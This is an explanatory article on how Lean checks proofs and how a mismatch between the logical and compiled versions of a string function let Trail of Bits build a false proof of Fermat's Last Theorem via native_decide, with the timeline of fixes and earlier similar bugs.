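# The Lean bug behind Trail of Bits' fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

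## How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the program most widely used to check mathematical proofs by computer. On 9 September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Lean would accept a few lines of code as a proof of the theorem. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, but these lines contain no argument for it. They exploit a text-handling function that gives one answer under Lean's logical rules and another when Lean runs it as compiled machine code. The bug was not in the kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid.

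A proof in a mathematics journal leaves out most of its steps because a trained reader can supply them, whereas a formal proof includes every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. He adds that there are generally so many steps that a computer has to check them. The software that does this is called a proof assistant. Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long.

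Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, the aim is to combine the convenience of automated tools with the trust that comes from a small logical core that other people can reimplement independently. Mathematicians have since built a shared library, mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count. Lean is also a general programming language, so users can both prove things about a definition and run it as a program.

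### From the written line to the kernel

The route from a typed line to a checked theorem is easiest to follow on something tiny. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* uses 1 + 1 = 2. The sum 2 + 2 = 4 works the same way and shows a little more of the machinery:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The word `theorem` introduces a name, the statement comes between the colon and `:=`, and the proof follows `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. In Lean a statement is a type, which in programming means a kind of value, such as a whole number, text or a list. A proof of the statement is a value of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking that the value has the type its author gave it.

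The line as typed leaves out several details. The symbol `2` could stand for a natural number, an integer or a real number, `+` could be addition in any of those systems, and `rfl` does not specify which thing equals itself. A large program called the elaborator fills in these details as it translates what people write into Lean's core language, a much sparser notation in which every type and argument appears explicitly. For this line, it picks the natural numbers and their addition, and expands `rfl` into the full proof that 2 + 2 equals 2 + 2.

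That result goes to the kernel. The kernel works out what the proof proves, 2 + 2 = 2 + 2, and compares it with what the theorem states, 2 + 2 = 4. The left sides are identical. On the right the kernel has to settle whether 2 + 2 and 4 are the same thing, and it does so by computing. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a successor operation S, which adds one, so that 2 is S(S(0)). Addition has two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + S(m) is S(n + m). Applying them gives

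2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

The two sides match, so the kernel accepts the theorem. Logicians call this step-by-step rewriting reduction. They call two expressions definitionally equal when reduction by the rules of the logic makes them the same, with no further argument.

In practice the kernel takes a shortcut with numerals, because counting up to a million by successors would take far too long. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own kernel, lists the operations for which a kernel may skip the successor rules and use an ordinary arithmetic routine: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, remainders, powers and comparisons. The kernel's correctness then also depends on that routine.

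Authors mostly write proofs using tactics, which are commands that build the core-language proof for them. For instance, the tactic `omega` can prove unaided that a + b is positive whenever a and b are. Tactics can be long and intricate programs, and users write new ones all the time, so some certainly contain bugs. These bugs do little harm because the kernel checks the proofs that tactics build. If a bug leads `omega` to build a proof with a faulty step, the kernel finds that the value does not have the type of the theorem and rejects it, and the author loses only some time. Brown CS1715's *LoVeXX ALookUnderTheHood Demo*, teaching material from a Brown University course, explains that the elaborator as a whole must submit each new declaration to the kernel. Proof assistants that work this way meet what specialists call the de Bruijn criterion, which means that one can believe a proof by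 relying on the small program that checks it, regardless of how the proof was found.

The one gap in this argument is that the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the right one to prove. When Nowak (2025) asked on Lean's public chat forum whether the elaborator counts as trusted code, Henrik Böving answered that in the usual sense it does not, but that it could still mistranslate what a person wrote. The kernel would then check a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Even if the translation is faithful, the author may have stated too little. LambdaClass points out that one can prove that a sorting function returns a list of the same length as its input without proving that the output is in order.

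A bug in the kernel is far more serious, because no later stage of Lean would catch it. The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes one that let a malicious metaprogram (code that runs while Lean processes a file) get the kernel to accept a proof of a contradiction "or any other theorem". The usual defence is to keep the kernel small and compare it with separate kernels written by other people. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean's own kernel is written in C++, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself.

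### Axioms, soundness and the damage from one contradiction

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can declare one in a single line. The kernel checks only that the statement is well-formed. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual warns that Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, so a theorem is only as trustworthy as the axioms it depends on. Some theorems depend on no axioms. Colboubrani (2025), who was collecting an example for each combination of axioms that can occur, chose 1 + 1 = 2 for this case.

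Most of mathematics needs a little more, and Lean supplies three standard axioms, which mathematicians regard as harmless. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* explains them at length; in brief they are:

- `propext`, propositional extensionality: if two statements imply each other, they are equal, so one can replace the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound`, which makes the standard construction of "counting related things as the same" work. If the relation is "leaves the same remainder on division by 7", then 3 and 10 become one and the same element.
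- `Classical.choice`, which produces an element of any collection that is known not to be empty, without a recipe for finding it.

These three axioms together imply the law of the excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false. A reader who finds all three in a theorem's list of axioms therefore learns only that the theorem belongs to ordinary mathematics.

A proof checker is sound if it accepts no proof of a false statement. Soundness can fail because the logic itself is inconsistent or because the program implements the logic incorrectly. There is good evidence that Lean's logic is consistent. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, cites his earlier proof that it is consistent if ordinary set theory is consistent together with a standard assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. He also reports that, during the rewrite that produced the current Lean 4, developers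 extended the kernel with features such as fast arithmetic on large numbers and more elaborate kinds of data type. The old consistency proof does not directly cover the logic with some of these features, and the extensions introduced a few soundness bugs. The previous version, Lean 3, had no reported soundness bugs in its kernel during its entire release history.

The trusted base is all the software that must be correct for a checked proof to be believed. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces a list of Carneiro's for this too. For an ordinary proof one relies on the logic, on the kernel that implements it, and on the operating system and hardware underneath. Tactics are not on the list. Nor is the Lean compiler, the part of Lean that turns definitions into runnable machine code, since a kernel can check a proof without running the programs that the proof is about. (A reader who relies on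 Lean's own display, and does not export the proof to a separate checker, also depends on the rest of Lean to report the kernel's verdict faithfully.)

Why should one bad proof matter so much in a library of hundreds of thousands of good ones? Because a single contradiction proves everything, and it takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose Lean has accepted a proof of some statement P and also a proof of "not P".
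2. In Lean, "not P" is by definition the implication "P implies False", where False is a statement that has no proof. Feeding the proof of P into this implication yields a proof of False.
3. Let Q be any statement at all. To prove Q from False, the rules ask for an argument covering each way in which a proof of False can arise. There are no such ways, so there is nothing to argue, and the proof of Q is complete.

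The manual illustrates the last step with a two-line file that declares False as an axiom and then derives 2 = 5 from it. *The Math Is Haunted*, overreacted's introduction to Lean for programmers, deliberately adds a bad axiom, uses it to prove 2 + 2 = 6, and notes that anything else would now follow too. The kernel makes no mistake in either case, because every step is valid and only the axiom is at fault. The difficulty of Q doesn't matter either, since once False has a proof, Fermat's Last Theorem takes no more work to prove than 2 = 5.

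### Reduction and native evaluation

Many proofs contain a calculation, and Lean has two ways to do it. The first is reduction, which the kernel used for 2 + 2 = 4 above. It rewrites the expression by the rules of the logic until it reaches an answer. A tactic called `decide` extends this to any statement that comes with a procedure for checking whether it is true, such as the statement that two given lists are equal. If the kernel reduces the procedure to `true`, Lean turns that result into a proof.

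Reduction is slow because the kernel manipulates symbolic expressions and does not work from the definition the programmer wrote. The manual's chapter on elaboration explains that Lean's core language has no general recursion (functions that call themselves), so the elaborator rewrites each recursive function in terms of a few primitive operations that are certain to terminate. For some functions, the rewritten version includes a proof that each call is smaller than the last, which slows the kernel further. The compiler instead takes the definition with its recursion intact and translates it into C, which an ordinary C compiler turns into machine code.

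Native evaluation uses this compiled code in a proof. The tactic `native_decide` is the most common way to request it. In the manual's example, the tactic proves that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. According to Lean's documentation of the underlying routine, Lean compiles the yes-or-no expression, runs it, checks that the answer is `true`, and then adds an axiom that the expression equals `true`. The tactic builds the rest of the proof on that axiom. The kernel treats the axiom like any other and checks that the theorem follows from it, without repeating the calculation.

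Until early 2026, the kernel itself called the compiled code, and all such proofs shared the same general-purpose axioms, including `Lean.trustCompiler`. In February, *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced a replacement in which the tactic runs the computation and each computation gets its own axiom. In Breitner's example, the axiom list for a small test theorem used to contain the standard three plus `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. After the change, it contained the standard three plus a single entry with `_native.bv_decide` in its name, which a user can click in the editor to jump to the tactic call that created it. The change took effect in Lean 4.29.0, and The Lean Language Reference lists it in the release notes as "One Axiom per Native Computation".

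Native evaluation enlarges the trusted base, whichever way Lean records it. Carneiro's list for compiled programs adds the Lean compiler, the C compiler, and every place where a library author has replaced a definition in compiled code with a faster hand-written substitute. Such substitutes are common for basic operations on numbers and text. The kernel uses only the original definition, so it does not check the substitute that the machine runs. The numeral shortcut inside the kernel carries a similar risk, but it covers a short, fixed list of operations, whereas native evaluation allows any function that Lean can compile.

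The two methods can behave differently without causing a contradiction. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* gives an expression that compiled code evaluates to 0 but on which the kernel gets stuck. This is safe because the kernel has produced no value that conflicts with the 0. A contradiction arises when both methods finish and disagree. If compiled code returns `true` for an expression that reduces to `false`, Lean has an axiom that the expression equals `true` and a kernel-checked proof that it equals `false`. Together these prove that `true` equals `false`, and any statement can be proved from that.

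Mathematicians and engineers accept the risk because some calculations would take too long by reduction. The tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-length strings of bits like those in processors, sends hard problems to an outside solver, gets back a certificate, and checks it with compiled Lean code. Users therefore have to trust the compiled checking code, but not the solver. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* considers honest uses of this kind generally trustworthy, since the extra code is fixed and its developers have vetted it. It is more cautious about direct use of native evaluation, where the proof's author chooses what to run.

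### What the blue marks and the axiom list mean

When someone finishes a proof in the usual Lean editor, two blue check marks appear beside the theorem. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, they mean that the elaborator has processed the statement successfully and that the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and the files it imports. According to the manual, this is enough for everyday work among honest colleagues.

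Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and fills the gap with `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove anything. A theorem whose own proof contains `sorry` gets no blue marks. But if an earlier lemma contains `sorry`, any theorem that uses the lemma can still get the marks, because the kernel has derived that theorem from what came before.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If the list contains nothing beyond `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, the proof is complete and adds no assumptions of its own. The entry `sorryAx` means the proof, or something it depends on, is unfinished. A name containing `_native` means some step relies on native evaluation. Any other name belongs to an axiom that somebody declared by hand, and the reader has to decide whether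 to accept it. Authors can also write the expected list into the file, so that Lean reports an error if a later change to a library introduces a new axiom.

The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had its blue marks, but `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, besides the three standard ones. The kernel had correctly derived the theorem from these four axioms, but the fourth was false.

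## The bug Trail of Bits found and the false proof built on it

Trail of Bits is a company that reviews other organisations' software for security flaws. Marc Ilunga writes in the company's post about Lean that it came across the bug while using GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI, to try out a new code-review "skill", a reusable set of instructions for one kind of task. Ilunga does not describe how the model and the company's staff divided the work, so the case is poor evidence of what GPT-5.6 could have found alone. The bug affects every stable release of Lean up to 4.33.1.

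Much of the post is an extended joke about Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, by the AI company Anthropic, Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book around 1637, and Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages. Fermat also claimed to have a truly marvelous proof that the margin was too narrow to hold. Trail of Bits' false proof is short enough to have fitted there, while the complete formal proof that Anthropic had announced five days before the post is, by Trail of Bits' figure, 13 million lines of Lean.

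The post is also an advertisement, since its last line invites readers to hire the firm for an audit. But Lean's release notes corroborate the main technical facts, naming the same function and listing two separate fixes for it.

### Cutting a piece out of a text

The function at fault is `String.Pos.Raw.extract`. It takes a string (a piece of text) and two positions, and returns the text between them. People use it for ordinary tasks. In *Basic string slicing*, a thread on Lean's chat forum, Wieser (2026) asked for a new way to extract the word "world", between positions 6 and 11, from "hello world". Robin Arnez suggested this function, as long as the text was limited to ASCII, the plain letters, digits and punctuation of an English keyboard.

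The proviso matters because positions are measured in bytes, and Lean stores text in the UTF-8 encoding, which uses one to four bytes per character. The Lean Language Reference's *Strings* uses the example "L∃∀N", which has four characters but eight bytes. L and N take one byte each, and ∃ and ∀ take three each. Positions 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8 fall at the edges of characters. Position 2 is in the middle of ∃, and position 50 is far past the end.

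Lean has two ways to represent a position in a string. A `String.Pos` is a byte count with a proof that it falls on a character boundary in that string. A `String.Pos.Raw` is only the count, which can be any natural number. The manual recommends `String.Pos` because it leads to less error handling and "fewer edge cases". The word `Raw` in the function's name therefore means that nobody has checked the positions.

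What should the function return when a position makes no sense? Users had discussed this two years earlier, when the function was simply called `String.extract`. (That name now belongs to a version that accepts only positions with a proof.) Cha (2024), in *the way String.extract handles invalid byte positions*, tried it on "ㄱㄴㄷ", three Korean letters of three bytes each, and got some odd results. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the external checker lean4lean, replied that the function in effect replaces any invalid position with the end of the text. His rule accounts for what Cha saw:

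| Bytes requested | Text returned | How the rule explains it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | ㄱ | Both positions are valid |
| 0 to 1 | ㄱㄴㄷ | Position 1 is inside the first letter, so the slice runs to the end |
| 3 to 4 | ㄴㄷ | Position 4 is inside the second letter, so the slice runs to the end |
| 4 to 6 | nothing | The slice would start at the end of the text |

Cha would have preferred "ㄱ" for the second request. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, answered that without further motivation the rule was "garbage in, garbage out". When Cha asked why Lean let garbage in, Carneiro said that not requiring extra guarantees about the inputs was easier in practice, and that users should not expect useful values from these functions when the inputs are invalid. A similar question came up about other functions in a December 2025 thread that Colboubrani took part in. A user suspected that two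 functions for working through an array handle a starting point beyond the array's end differently, and Henrik Böving suggested writing up a proposal for a change.

This policy is reasonable for ordinary programming, since a programmer who asks for half a letter shouldn't expect a meaningful answer. But in Lean's logic a function has one definite value for every input, including invalid ones, and a proof can use that value. If a proof relies on running the compiled function, the compiled code must therefore return exactly the same value as the definition, even when the input is invalid.

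### The same slice, empty and full

The false proof calls `String.Pos.Raw.extract` to get a one-byte slice starting at a position far larger than the length of any real text. Lean's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. The empty string agrees with Carneiro's 2024 rule, because the start and end positions are both invalid and both become the end of the text, so the slice is empty.

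Two versions of the function exist because Lean represents text in two ways. In the logic, a string is an array of bytes and a proof that they are valid UTF-8, which is convenient for proving things. In a compiled program, a string is a block of memory that holds the bytes, the byte count, the amount of space set aside and the character count. According to the Lean Language Reference, the runtime (the support code that compiled Lean programs run on) provides optimised versions of the string operations for this second form. The kernel does not check those versions against the definitions, a risk that the reference documents in its guidance on validating proofs.

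The published release notes mention only "gigantic slice limits", which doesn't explain why the compiled code returned the whole string. Very large numbers are a likely source of trouble because a position in the logic has no upper limit, while a compiled string records its sizes in fixed-width machine fields. However, that difference alone doesn't explain this particular result.

The text was "a truly marvelous proof." Lean's ordinary evaluator shows that the slice is empty, while native evaluation yields an axiom that the same slice contains the whole phrase. Together, these results imply that the empty string equals the phrase. Lean can also prove that an empty string and a non-empty one are different, which gives a proof of False. Any statement follows from False, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

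Nothing before the final step involves powers or whole numbers. The absurdity is obvious because the theorem is famous, but a false proof of an obscure lemma in the middle of a large project would rest on the same contradiction and be harder to notice.

### Reading the axiom list

The published axiom list for the theorem, which Ilunga named `flt`, has the three standard axioms and a fourth entry, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the genuine proof relies on only the three standard axioms.

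The fourth entry is the only difference between the two lists, and its name can be read in parts:

- `flt` is the theorem whose proof introduced the axiom.
- `_native` marks the result of native evaluation.
- `native_decide` is the tactic that ran the computation.
- `ax_1_1` appears to be a serial number, which keeps this axiom apart from any others that the same proof might create.

Here the computation checked the contents of the slice. The compiled code returned `true`, so the axiom matches what the machine computed. But the axiom is false for the function defined in Lean's logic, because under that definition the slice is empty.

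Legitimate proofs that use `bv_decide` also have `_native` entries, so such an entry does not by itself show that a proof is wrong. But a reader who traced this one to the tactic call that created it would find a calculation about a piece of text in a supposed proof about sums of powers. Even without knowing about the bug, the reader could see that the calculation doesn't belong there.

Before 4.29.0, when all such proofs shared the same general-purpose axioms, the reader would have had to search for that calculation.

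### Why the check marks appeared

Lean showed blue marks for `flt` because the tactic had run the compiled code and recorded the result as an axiom before the kernel received the proof. The kernel only had to check that the theorem followed from the available axioms, which it did.

Lean withholds the marks from a theorem whose own proof contains `sorry`, because it can detect an unfinished proof mechanically. It still grants them to a theorem that rests on a false axiom, since it has no general way to tell a false axiom from a true one. The Lean Language Reference lists custom axioms among the things that the axiom list guards against and the marks do not. According to the manual, the marks are meaningful only if nobody has declared and used an unsound axiom.

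Trail of Bits says the bug is not a kernel soundness issue, which is right by the usual meaning of the term. The kernel computed the slice correctly from the definition and made no invalid step afterwards. For contrast, the post links to the fix for an error in the kernel itself. In that error, which Lean's developers track as #14806, a specially constructed input led the kernel to accept a proof of False. Readers can't rely on an axiom list to reveal that kind of error, because the fault is in the derivation rather than the assumptions.

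The distinction is slightly less clear in versions before 4.29.0, where a wrong answer from the runtime passed through the kernel on its way into the proof. Even so, the error was in the string function, and a user who avoided native evaluation could not run into this contradiction on any version.

At the end of the post, Ilunga calls for more work on lean4lean and other alternative kernels, so that people do not accept proofs that exploit faults in theorem provers. Alternative kernels help against kernel errors, but they do not quite address this bug. According to The Lean Language Reference, external checkers cannot check proofs by native evaluation, because they have no access to the Lean compiler. A second kernel could confirm that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the four axioms, but that was never in doubt. The post also advises following Lean's guidance on validating proofs from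 outside, which would have exposed this proof.

### A memory fault and a wrong answer

Lean's developers dealt with the report, issue #14684, in two steps, because the function had two faults.

One was a use-after-free. A running program reserves a block of memory for each string and releases it when it has finished with the string. In a use-after-free, the program keeps using the block after releasing it. The block may by then contain something else, so the program can crash or return nonsense, and in bad cases an attacker can influence what it does. The fault arose when a program called `String.Pos.Raw.extract` with extremely large limits, so it could affect anyone who ran compiled Lean code, including people who didn't use Lean to prove theorems.

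The developer hargoniX opened a fix, #14687, about 90 minutes after the report. The Lean team merged it into the main version of the code roughly three hours after the report.

The other fault was the disagreement between the definition and the compiled code. Trail of Bits calls this the "remaining semantic mismatch", so the memory fix evidently did not remove it, and a contradiction could presumably still be derived in the development version for some days. The mismatch would matter little to most programs, because a program that reads text at an invalid position already has a bug, whether it gets back nothing or everything. It matters for native evaluation because a program that runs without crashing but returns the wrong string is enough for the false proof.

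Another developer, Rob23oba, fixed the mismatch in #14717 five days after the report, and the issue was then closed. According to the notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc1* (2026), the change also introduced a faster routine for `String.extract`, the version that accepts only proven positions. The new routine assumes that its positions are valid, which is sound because each one comes with a proof, whereas the code behind the raw function has to handle any number it receives. The faster routine is still additional runtime code that anyone using native evaluation has to trust.

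### When it happened

Trail of Bits gives the time from the report to each fix but not the date of the report. Other public records narrow the date to a window of about nine days.

Trail of Bits cannot have filed its report, #14684, before 28 July. Leonardo de Moura writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Kiran Gopinathan opened #14576 on that date. GitHub, the site where Lean's developers keep their code, numbers reports and fixes in a single sequence, so the report with the higher number came later.

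Trail of Bits must have filed the report by about 5 August. Both fixes, #14687 and #14717, first appeared in 4.34.0-rc1, a release candidate (a trial version published ahead of a stable one). Its notes are dated 10 August, and the second fix came five days after the report. Early August is more likely than late July, because 108 issue numbers separate the July issue from the string bug, and only 44 separate the string bug from #14728, another change in the same release candidate. This estimate is rough because developers do not open issues at a steady rate.

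| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July to about 5 August | Trail of Bits files issue #14684 | Inferred from the issue numbers and release notes |
| About 90 minutes after the report | hargoniX opens the memory fix, #14687 | Trail of Bits |
| About three hours after the report | The Lean team merges the memory fix | Trail of Bits |
| Five days after the report | Rob23oba's fix for the mismatch, #14717, closes the issue | Trail of Bits |
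| 10 August | Release candidate 4.34.0-rc1 comes out with both fixes | Lean Language Reference |
| 9 September | Trail of Bits publishes the false proof | Trail of Bits |

The fixes took longer to reach a stable version. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) dates that stable release to 10 August, the same day as the first release candidate for 4.34.0. The stable release still had the bug, which the release candidate fixed. The second release candidate followed on 21 August, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026) again lists both fixes, the memory fix under "Library" and the other under "Compiler". The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) dates the first stable version with the fixes to 14 September.

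Trail of Bits therefore published its false proof five days before any stable version of Lean would reject it. The notes for the August release candidate had already named the function, the memory fault and the mismatch, so the firm did not reveal a secret. Its post also came at least five weeks after the report.

Trail of Bits cannot have found the bug by inspecting Anthropic's proof. It had already reported the bug when Anthropic's model started work on the proof, which was on 7 August according to Anthropic's timeline. The Trail of Bits post appeared later, soon after Anthropic's announcement, which Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, dates to 4 September. The finished proof also cannot have used the contradiction between the two versions of the string function, because it has no `_native` axiom.

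### How Lean's developers and users responded

The developers had a first fix ready within 90 minutes, and Ilunga thanks hargoniX, Rob23oba and the Lean team for the fast turnaround. However, they did not treat the bug as an emergency for people on stable versions. Version 4.33.1 still has the bug, even though it is a revision of 4.33.0 and so cannot have come out before 10 August, when both fixes were available. They moved faster on the kernel bug of late July. De Moura reports that the team pushed a fix an hour after it was reported, and new patch releases were out by 1 August.

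The notes for the stable release suggest the same ranking. In the Lean Language Reference, the highlights of 4.34.0 begin with three ways to prove False, two in the kernel and one in the runtime's memory management. The string fixes come much further down, under "Performance and Robustness", beside a fix for files that Lean silently cut short when a disk was full. Both the string bug and the memory-management error were in the runtime, but the memory-management error could corrupt the official kernel as it ran, and the developers counted it as a soundness issue.

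This ranking seems right for proofs, since anyone who reads the axiom list will see a clear warning. It is more debatable for the use-after-free, which could affect a compiled program that has no axiom list. But the fault could do harm only if the program accepted extremely large positions, and few programs have a reason to do that.

The bug seems to have caused little argument among users. Two months later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explained how to interpret claims that Lean has verified a theorem, and advised readers to run some tests before believing AI-written Lean code. In the post, an imagined sceptic points out that Lean has had a soundness bug and could well have more, with a link to the July kernel error.

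## Earlier contradictions from compiled code in Lean

The users who reacted calmly to the Trail of Bits bug had seen similar bugs before. *Array.anyM is inconsistent* (Yoshida, 2023) reported a bug in a function that searches an array, a numbered list of values. When a caller asked the function to search past the array's end, its definition and its compiled code gave opposite answers. Martin Dvořák replied with what he called the most important corollary, a few lines that used the mismatch to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits did the same with a string almost three years later. Somebody had filed the array bug about ten months before Yoshida's message. A maintainer fixed it two days after the message and thought nobody had had time earlier.

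### The Array.foldl bug of December 2025

The best-documented case involves `Array.foldl`, a function that goes through an array from left to right and combines the elements into one result. For example, with addition and a starting value of 0, it adds up the numbers in the array. The caller can also choose where to start and stop.

*Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, 22 December 2025) describes what happened when the stopping position was past the end of the array. The example summed an array of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with a stopping position of 5. The definition moved the stopping position back to the end and returned 6, but the compiled code skipped the array and returned the starting value, 0. Reduction therefore proved that the sum was 6 and native evaluation proved that it was 0, and together they gave a proof of False.

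cmlsharp filed the bug as issue #11773, and Henrik Böving, one of Lean's developers, had a fix ready within an hour of the first message. In the meantime Eric Wieser had renamed the forum thread so that it would not draw "more attention than necessary". He explained that everyone knew `native_decide` had soundness bugs, and that people should still report each one they found. cmlsharp then offered to rename the issue too. The renaming hid very little, since the thread stayed public and its title still mentions a proof of False. What the title makes clear is that the proof needs `native_decide`, which spares a passing reader the fear that the kernel has failed.

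The developers could remove the contradiction by changing either version to match the other. As cmlsharp read the fix, they kept the compiled code's behaviour, so a range that runs past the end of the array now counts as empty in the logic too. This choice is unusual. In a quick survey of other languages, cmlsharp found that most either stop with an error, as Rust and Haskell do, or cut the range off at the end of the array, as Python and JavaScript do.

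The next morning another user, GasStationManager, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had found a way to crash the fixed version with a bad starting position. The same few lines of `Array.foldl` could therefore cause both a wrong answer and a memory fault, as the string function did eight months later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026) lists the fix for the mismatch, #11774, alongside two other repairs to the fast version. The stable release came out on 17 February, eight weeks after the report. The developers evidently saw no more need to hurry than they later would with the string bug.

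### Why the two versions can disagree

Lean gives library authors two markers for replacing a definition with faster code. `implemented_by` makes the compiler use a different Lean function, and `extern` makes it call code from outside Lean, typically written in C. Lean's documentation for `implemented_by` warns that nobody checks whether the replacement is equivalent to the original, and that a wrong one makes it possible to prove False with `native_decide`. In one of its examples, the fast version of a function that compares two arrays first checks whether they are at the same memory address. If so, it can skip comparing the elements. The marker is useful here because Lean's logic has no concept of memory addresses, so an author cannot write this check as an ordinary definition.

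A safer marker, `csimp`, requires a proof that the two functions are equal, but it does not work for functions that step outside the logic, as the memory test does. The fast version of `Array.foldl` had a related difficulty. It relied on the length of an array fitting into a single machine word. This is true of every array in a real computer, but it cannot be proved in Lean, because an array in the logic can have any length. cmlsharp suggested proving the two versions equal on the assumption that the length fits. That proof would have failed for the bad stopping position, exposing the bug.

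In February 2025, Meiburg (2025) proposed in *idea* an option that would stop native evaluation from running replaced functions, hoping that mathematicians would then accept `native_decide` more widely. Wieser pointed out that such a version could not add natural numbers, since Lean's fast arithmetic is a replacement. Meiburg then scaled the proposal back to a setting that would trust the compiler and Lean's core library but none of the user's own code.

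Some contradictions do not involve replaced functions. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, found a calculation with 64-bit whole numbers for which the kernel gave the largest such number and the compiled code gave 1. The compiler had translated a correct definition wrongly, so a complete record of replaced functions would not have revealed the error. Irving's routine tests for a numerical library had caught it, and had caught a similar error before. Böving fixed the new error in under five hours and remarked that the developers should perhaps start fuzzing the code generator, which means running it on many random programs to find failures.

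These mismatches can also harm programs that prove no theorems. A Lean program may skip the check that a position lies inside an array if its author has proved that the position is always valid. If the compiled code then computes a different position from the one in the proof, the program can read memory outside the array. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, therefore argued that any contradiction provable with `native_decide` breaks Lean's memory safety, the guarantee that ordinary code cannot corrupt or misread memory. He suggested calling such a fault a safety bug, and reserved "soundness bug" for a proof of False that uses only the kernel and the three standard axioms.

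### "Unsound by design"

In *Trusting native_decide*, Voss (2025) asked how anyone could come to trust the tactic rigorously, and guessed that formally proving the compiler correct might take tens of millions of dollars of labour. Carneiro replied in May 2025 that the current compiler was "unsound by design". He meant that Lean lets authors install replacements without proof, so nothing in the design rules out a contradiction, not that the compiler usually gives wrong answers. In his view, Lean's axioms are inconsistent by design in the same sense, because they include `sorryAx`, and this does no damage as long as users can see which theorems depend on it. But when Voss asked whether the replacements in Lean's own core library were at least consistent with one another, Carneiro said they definitely were not, and pointed to the functions for input and output.

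He proposed banning the two markers or allowing only an approved list, and tracking the axioms behind every `csimp` proof. Users would then have the equivalent of `#print axioms` for compiled code. The tracking has to happen during compilation, he said, because the finished file does not record how the compiler produced it.

Jason Rute thought there were better approaches than verifying the whole compiler. The developers could close the known holes, so that any new contradiction would at least point to a real compiler bug. Users could treat a native result as a first approximation and later replace it with a proof that the kernel checks in full. A new tactic could handle the most common calculations, also with full kernel checking. The developers could also make the kernel faster and use lean4lean to prove each improvement correct. Voss objected that most of this would reduce the need for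 `native_decide` without making it more trustworthy. Rute was content with that because he considered `native_decide` a crutch.

A faster kernel is the riskiest of these proposals unless it comes with proofs of correctness. Additions to the kernel's list of built-in operations had already caused two soundness bugs, by Carneiro's count.

An approved list limited to arithmetic would have excluded the array and string functions, and so prevented the contradictions of 2023, 2025 and 2026, but it would also have made native evaluation useless for much of what people do with it. A list that included the whole core library, as Meiburg wanted, would have prevented none of the three contradictions, because the functions involved all belong to that library.

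### Why Lean keeps native evaluation

The day before the `Array.foldl` report, in the thread *Automated verification of native_decide*, started by GasStationManager (2025), Thomas Bloom asked why `native_decide` exists if it sometimes yields false proofs, and whether it undermines the entire point of Lean. He said he knew none of the technical details. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered that Lean has uses beyond proving theorems. He said that it is easy to cheat with the tactic, but that people who don't cheat can use it for fast, accurate calculations, much as they use Python without any formal verification.

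Böving defended a more specific use of compiled code, in which someone writes a procedure for deciding a certain kind of question, proves in Lean that the procedure is correct, and then runs it at full speed, with no opportunity for a third party to slip in code. This can be several orders of magnitude faster than reduction. His main example is the tactic `bv_decide`, whose compiled code checks certificates that can run to hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. The code also has to repeat the translation of the original statement into a circuit of yes-or-no gates, to confirm that the outside solver worked on the right problem. Böving argued that writing out each step for the kernel would not help, because that record would be just as hard for the kernel to process as the certificate.

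Böving and Carneiro had already argued about `bv_decide` in May, in a thread Carneiro started called *ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro, 2025). Carneiro complained that users of native evaluation were trusting an unbounded set of compiler extensions. Böving replied that the set is bounded for `bv_decide`, because the tactic runs only code from the core library, which anyone can review and which gets more testing than almost any other Lean code.

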